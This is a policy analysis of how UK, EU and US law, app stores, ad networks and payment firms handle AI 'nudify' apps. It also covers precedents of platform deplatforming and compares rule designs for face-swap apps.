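Under the Act, a company that stores material for its users commits no offence if it didn't know that the material was a nudify tool and removed it promptly on finding out. This protection covers any service available over the internet, which seems to include app stores. A store that received a list like the Tech Transparency Project's and did nothing could lose the protection, but prosecutors would still have to prove the offence itself. The Act doesn't define "promptly".

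The offence is harder to apply to ad networks. An advertiser may be offering to supply a nudify tool, but the network only displays the offer. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that the network helped the advertiser commit the crime, and that argument would depend on what the network's staff knew.

Directors and managers can go to prison if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. The offence also applies to UK nationals and UK companies abroad. Foreign sellers who use anonymous domain registrations are much harder to prosecute, so it is easier to put pressure on a store with a British office.

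The nudify offence doesn't cover possession of a ready-made tool. The same Act creates a separate offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images, and that offence does cover possession, with up to five years in prison, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. A possession offence can apply to people who run open-weight models at home, where app stores and ad networks can't stop them, but the police still have to find them.

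### The EU's ban on nudify systems

The EU bans selling, putting into service or using in the EU any AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material.

Under the amending law's introductory recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, a developer breaks the ban if its system is intended to make these images, or if anyone can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A developer can't escape the second condition by calling the product a photo editor. The EU's test depends on what the app does, not on its primary purpose as in AB 621. The 109 face-swap apps that made every nude image in the Cornell and Georgetown audit seem to be clear examples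 of apps that fail this test.

But the ban doesn't cover every image that the audits counted. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, and most bikini edits would fall under that exclusion. Outside auditors checking compliance would therefore need to test for nudity separately, or they would wrongly accuse some developers of breaking the law.

Under the recitals, safeguards for open-weight models should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals probably counts as significant, so the person who did it and sold the result would be responsible, not the original developer. A developer who learns of misuse must take corrective measures, but only reasonable ones, and the recitals list open-source release as a factor to consider. This is realistic because the developer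 can't recall the file, but it leaves existing copies in circulation.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticizes lawmakers in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for rushing the ban through the wrong procedure when the AI Act already had one for reviewing its list of prohibitions. The group also points out that EU companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the ban to reach further. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites showed in or associated with deepfake pornography. In 22 of these cases, the material was a "gateway" page that linked to a nudify app beside the member's biography or portrait. The owner of such a page neither makes the image nor runs the app, so Shultz and colleagues ask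 for the rules to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment firms and web hosts to be legally required to check whom they serve.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The AI Act's ban concerns placing a system on the market, which in EU law means making it available for the first time. The developer normally does this. A store that carries someone else's app looks more like a distributor, so app stores are not the obvious targets of the ban.

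The DSA applies to app stores directly. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services might spread illegal content, fuel gender-based violence or harm minors, and then to reduce those risks. These platforms include Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search, Facebook and Instagram. Nudify apps used to break mainly the stores' own rules, but since December 2 the AI Act's ban has also made them illegal products in the EU, so the stores have to treat their spread as a legal risk under the DSA.

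On that day the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests are an early step, not an accusation. The answers could include figures that outside audits can't obtain, such as how many apps the stores rejected before listing. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until January 8, 2027.

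The DSA also requires the public ad archives that let researchers trace thousands of nudify ads to GatherOne. Each entry must show the ad, its advertiser and payer, when it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. But when a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, the archive replaces the ad and both names with the reason for removal. Researchers therefore have to record offenders' names before the platform removes their ads.

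The European Commission has fined one platform, X, over its ad archive. It imposed the €120 million fine in December 2025, partly because the archive was hard to use and left out information such as who had paid for an ad. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its obstacles to researchers, but not nudify ads. No regulator or court appears to have penalized an app store or ad network for distributing or advertising nudify tools.

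The Parliament study also shows the DSA's limits. The act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm Shultz and colleagues found was on small sites, often outside the EU. The act also sets no fixed deadline for removing an image, unlike the 48-hour rules in the United States and Britain. The researchers found that search engines still listed pages from websites that no longer existed, which affected 26 members. They propose that search engines drop every result from a domain once authorities have seized it.

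### Competition law opens the phone

These laws push stores to reject more apps, but competition law can give rejected apps another way to reach users. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Apple and Google since March 2024, requires them to let people install apps from rival stores. iPhone users in the EU can therefore install apps that Apple would not allow in its own store. Apple still checks these apps, but mainly for security problems and fraud, and it can't apply all of its own store's content rules.

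In February 2025, a rival store in the EU released a pornography app for the iPhone. Apple said it would never offer the app in its own store and had been forced to allow its release. The app was legal and showed existing videos, so it isn't a precedent for nudify apps, which the AI Act now bans from every store. But enforcement falls first on whoever runs the store, and a small store has fewer reviewers and is exempt from the DSA's strictest rules. The Commission is thus asking Apple how it keeps nudify apps out while requiring it to allow stores it doesn't control.

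In the United States, the game developer Epic has sued both Apple and Google. After a jury found that Google had illegally monopolized Android app distribution, a judge ordered it in October 2024 to open Google Play to rival stores, and an appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. In November 2025, Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would change the order's terms.

Epic's case against Apple is more relevant to San Francisco's letters. In April 2025 a judge ordered Apple to let US apps link to outside websites for payment and barred it from charging a commission on those sales. An appeals court later allowed Apple to seek some commission but still required it to allow the links. If a nudify app takes payment on its own website, Apple no longer processes the sale, which weakens the claim most likely to survive Section 230 and could make Apple harder to hold responsible for the app.

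### Identity and age checks close it again

Google has meanwhile been extending its control over apps from outside its store. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android phones, which include nearly all those sold outside China, would install only apps from developers whose identity Google had verified. It planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to expand worldwide from 2027. After protests from independent developers, it promised to let experienced users install unverified apps if they accept the risk.

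Google's plan checks who the developer is, not what the app does, so a verified developer could still distribute stalkerware from a website. But Google would know whom to act against and could stop new installations, neither of which it can do with an anonymous seller. Verification could therefore make it riskier for stalkerware sellers to move customers to sideloaded versions. The benefit depends on how hard the route for experienced users is to follow, because these sellers already write step-by-step guides. Verification would have little effect on nudify sellers because they can work through the browser.

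In 2025 Utah and then Texas passed laws requiring app stores to establish each user's age group and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the Texas law on free-speech grounds that December, days before it was due to take effect. Under a milder California law that applies from January 2027, the phone's owner or a parent enters an age when setting up the phone, which then passes the age group to apps. The California law doesn't require parental consent for each download.

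Laws that require parental consent could extend this protection to teenagers whose parents never turned the controls on. But the Tech Transparency Project's October audit found dozens of nudify apps that parents could still approve on its restricted accounts, so requiring consent would help little while the listings look harmless. These laws also would not apply to nudify websites, few of which verify age.

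## What does it cost to make private platforms the enforcers?

AB 621 and the EU's rules rely on companies to turn customers away. Natasha Tusikov, a criminologist, examined an earlier version of this approach in her 2017 book *Chokepoints*. Governments and brand owners had persuaded internet and payment companies to act against counterfeit goods through informal agreements. Tusikov argues that these agreements turned a few large companies into global regulators with little democratic accountability. Counterfeits were already illegal, and her objection has more force when companies refuse lawful business, as they did in several cases between 2013 and 2025.

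### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, lawyers at the US Justice Department proposed pursuing fraudulent merchants through the banks and payment processors that handled their money. The department called the plan Operation Choke Point and issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013.

The House Oversight Committee's *DOJ’s Operation Choke Point Secretly Pressured Banks to Cut Ties* (2014) accused the Justice Department of trying to "choke out" lawful companies it found objectionable. Regulators had labeled coin dealers, gun sellers and short-term lenders as high-risk. The committee said banks learned that serving certain merchants created a "reputational risk" that could bring a federal investigation. It said the banks responded by leaving whole lines of business, and that senior officials knew they were doing so.

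Later inquiries supported only part of this account. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the bank regulator that had published the high-risk list. Its inspector general's report, *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks. Among the 23 banks reviewed, it found no pressure to drop any merchant on the list except payday lenders. FDIC staff had used "moral suasion", or informal urging, to discourage banks from processing payments for those lenders. The Justice Department's ethics office also found no effort to improperly pressure lawful businesses, American Banker reported. But the office called some of the complaints understandable because some internal memos seemed to disparage payday lending for reasons unrelated to the law the department was enforcing, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

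Informal pressure made the dispute hard to settle. A lender who lost an account had no official decision to challenge, and a bank could drop a customer as too risky without proof of fraud. The Justice Department confirmed in August 2017 that the operation had ended, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2017). Payday lenders who had sued the FDIC settled with it in 2019, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) reported. In April 2026 the FDIC and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), abandoned reputation risk altogether and may no longer criticize a bank on that ground, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026).

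Nudify tools differ from payday loans because the EU and Britain have made it illegal to supply such tools, so a company that refuses them is not punishing a lawful trade. Face-swap apps are more like payday loans. A store that fears legal action by San Francisco could drop all face-swap apps, including those with working filters, just as banks dropped whole lines of business.

### The adult games

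The 2026 rule restrains regulators, but payment companies can still refuse merchants to protect their own brands. In July 2025 the campaign group Collective Shout asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others to stop serving game stores that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. The group argued that games endorsing the abuse of women undermine efforts to reduce violence against women, according to *Itch.io is the latest marketplace to crack down on adult games* (Ha, 2025).

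Within days, Steam, a large store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and began removing games from sale. Its owner, Valve, told 404 Media that losing payment methods would have stopped customers from buying other games too. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all adult pages from search and browsing without warning creators. It explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that it had over 2 million product pages, could not rely on users' tags to identify the offending ones, and was too small to push back. 404 Media found that Collective Shout had relied on the same kind of tags when it claimed that the stores hosted hundreds of such games.

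Nobody accepted responsibility for the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game and allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not dealt with it directly, despite Valve's request, and that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) printed both statements. A developer who wanted to appeal would not have known which company to ask.

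Collective Shout's argument depends on how games affect the people who play them, which is hard to establish. A fake nude harms the person in the picture whatever its effect on viewers. A payment company could therefore refuse nudify apps because they harm identifiable people and still process payments for lawful fiction. If it refuses them because they embarrass the brand, it has no clear reason to keep processing payments for lawful fiction that also embarrasses it.

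### ICEBlock

Joshua Aaron's iPhone app ICEBlock let people report where they had seen US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. It had more than a million users when Apple removed it on October 2, 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helps represent Aaron, argues in its *Amended Complaint* (2026) that government threats coerced Apple into suppressing lawful speech.

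The Justice Department's best argument for removal was safety, since someone could use such an app to find and attack agents. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps* records that Google removed a related app on the same day. Google cited policy violations and said the department had not approached it.

Safety is a weaker explanation for the removal of Eyes Up, an app that collects videos of ICE operations. Apple reviewed and approved the app, then removed it a month later under a rule against "mean-spirited" content, according to FIRE's *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al*. FIRE, a free-speech group, sued on behalf of the app's creator and the organizer of a Facebook group about ICE sightings. In April 2026 a federal judge found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple and Facebook, as Techdirt's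 *Court To Bondi* (2026) reported. In November, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*, the government accepted a permanent order, which binds officials but not Apple.

Aaron's own case was still undecided in July, according to Vamshidhar and Martire's *Aaron v. Bondi* (2026). The government argues that he lacks standing, meaning he hasn't met the conditions for bringing the claim (*Defendants’ Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

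Other governments use the App Store more heavily. Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's demand in 2025, up from 171 in 2024, 12 in 2023 and seven in 2022, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026).

Apple could already remove any app from its store, so a ban on nudify apps gives it no new power. The wording of the ban matters more. Apple could use a rule against "just plain creepy" content to remove a nudify app or an app that annoys a government, much as it used "mean-spirited" against Eyes Up. Its October 2026 rule on non-consensual intimate images would be very hard to apply to a map of ICE sightings. Narrow rules won't stop a determined government, but they make it easier to see when a company has misapplied one.

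### 423 apps restored

According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' demand that year, 39 of them in the United States. A footnote attributes all 39 to a law aimed at apps from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The count therefore excludes ICEBlock, although the Attorney General said on television that she had demanded its removal. The report captures formal orders better than informal pressure, which was also hardest to trace in Operation Choke Point.

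Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025 for all reasons. Developers filed 26,305 appeals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6% of the number of appeals. By itself, this low rate could mean that Apple makes few mistakes or that it seldom admits them. Apple says in a footnote that most appealed removals involved fraud or illegality. This is plausible, because fraud and the removal of old apps account for nearly 98% of Apple's reported removals.

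For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing about nudify apps from the 1.6% figure. Apple removed only 360 apps in the year under its rule on sexual and pornographic material, and it doesn't publish appeal results by rule. It also rejected 151,159 submissions under its safety guidelines, which include that rule, but didn't report how many were for nudify tools. An outside reviewer could learn much more by re-examining a random sample of the 360 removals and of the developers' appeals.

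Apple publishes these annual figures under its 2021 settlement of a lawsuit by developers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). Some other figures are public because of EU law. PPC Land reported, from a filing in a format set by the European Commission, that ads Apple removed from the App Store in the first half of 2026 had already been shown 12.3 million times. EU law also requires Apple to run a complaint system for developers. Apple received 48 complaints in the year to July 2025 and took about four days to handle each, according to its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

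Stores have a fair reason not to give every developer a hearing before removal. A nudify app can do a great deal of harm in the weeks that a hearing would take, and advance warning would let a dishonest seller move its customers to a website. These risks justify removing an app quickly, but not keeping the reasons secret or refusing to reconsider the decision afterward. The case for quick removal also doesn't apply to a face-swap developer who forgot to install a filter, because a warning may be enough.

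### Two companies and everyone else

Apple and Google gain from rules that make their stores the only safe place to get an app. The clearest case is Google's plan to verify developers outside its store, which would require developers who have never used Google Play to register with Google. The adult-games dispute suggests that the burden falls hardest on smaller distributors. Steam already approved each product page, so it could remove particular games, while itch.io hid all its adult games.

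Defenders of app store controls can answer that a control point is useful because it is concentrated, as with the spammers' banks. Competition and safety also conflict less if the same legal rules cover the apps in every store, as they do under the EU's ban on nudify systems. A small store could check for such apps with little effort, since the Tech Transparency Project's test needed only a few AI-generated photos.

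### What lawful users lose

The same image tools have lawful uses. People put a friend's face into a film scene as a joke, adult performers edit pictures of themselves, and artists work with the nude figure. Researchers who build detectors for sexual images need models that produce such images.

A nudity filter affects the first group little, since face-swap apps with a working filter could still swap faces in clothed pictures. Adult performers lose more, because a store that cannot verify consent refuses everyone, including those who consented. Civitai went further by removing even harmless models of real people to keep working with payment companies.

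Open weights reduce these losses, because an artist or researcher can run a model at home without a store's approval. But a performer who doesn't know how to run a model needs a ready-made interface as much as the teenager the rule is meant to stop, so she loses the tool too. Nobody appears to have measured how many lawful users are in her position.

### Three ways to write the rule

A store can ban apps for what they claim to do, such as undressing people. It can ban a capability, such as putting one person's face on another person's body. Or it can allow the capability and require a safeguard that reviewers can test. Applying each rule to the 155 apps in the face-swap audit by Daffalla and colleagues would give a rough comparison, if the 109 apps that made every nude image and the 16 that made some count as unsafe.

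| Rule | Unsafe apps removed (of 125) | Safe apps removed (of 30) | How sellers could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the label | 0 | 0 | Keep descriptions bland |
| Ban face-swapping | 125 | 30 | Present the app as a general photo editor |
| Require a filter that refuses all four test images | 125 | 0 | Add a filter, or switch it off after review |

The label rule removes nothing because none of the store descriptions mentioned nudity. It would do better against apps that appear in searches for "nudify", at least until their sellers rewrote the listings. Labels can also cause a store to remove too much, as itch.io found when it could not rely on its users' tags.

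The safeguard rule looks perfect here only because the same four images determine both which apps are unsafe and which ones the store removes. Real reviewers would make mistakes, such as missing some of the 16 partly safe apps if they tested only one image. Operators could also remove the filter after approval, and some filters would refuse lawful pictures, such as a holiday photo in swimwear.

Even with those errors, the safeguard rule is the best of the three for dual-use apps. It gives developers a reason to fix their products, since an app that adds a filter can stay in the store. Under a ban on face-swapping, a developer gains nothing by adding one. A label ban still makes sense for apps that openly offer to undress people, because reviewers can reject those without testing them.

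### The people in the pictures

If stores and ad networks do nothing, the harm falls on people who never used the app. Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse in Britain, Australia and New Zealand for a study published in 2021. Victims described their lives as divided into before and after the abuse, and said the harm continued because the pictures could resurface at any time. The study covered genuine photos as well as altered ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of nudified images.

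In Thorn's survey of young Americans, about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, roughly three times as many as admitted making one. Most of the people depicted are women, and Shultz and colleagues found that this was true even among members of the European Parliament.

A developer whose app Apple wrongly removes loses income but can appeal, though the process is poor, while a woman whose photo is misused with an app has no way to appeal Apple's decision to approve it. Stores could give victims a way to challenge approvals without a new law by testing any app a victim names and publishing how long they took to act.
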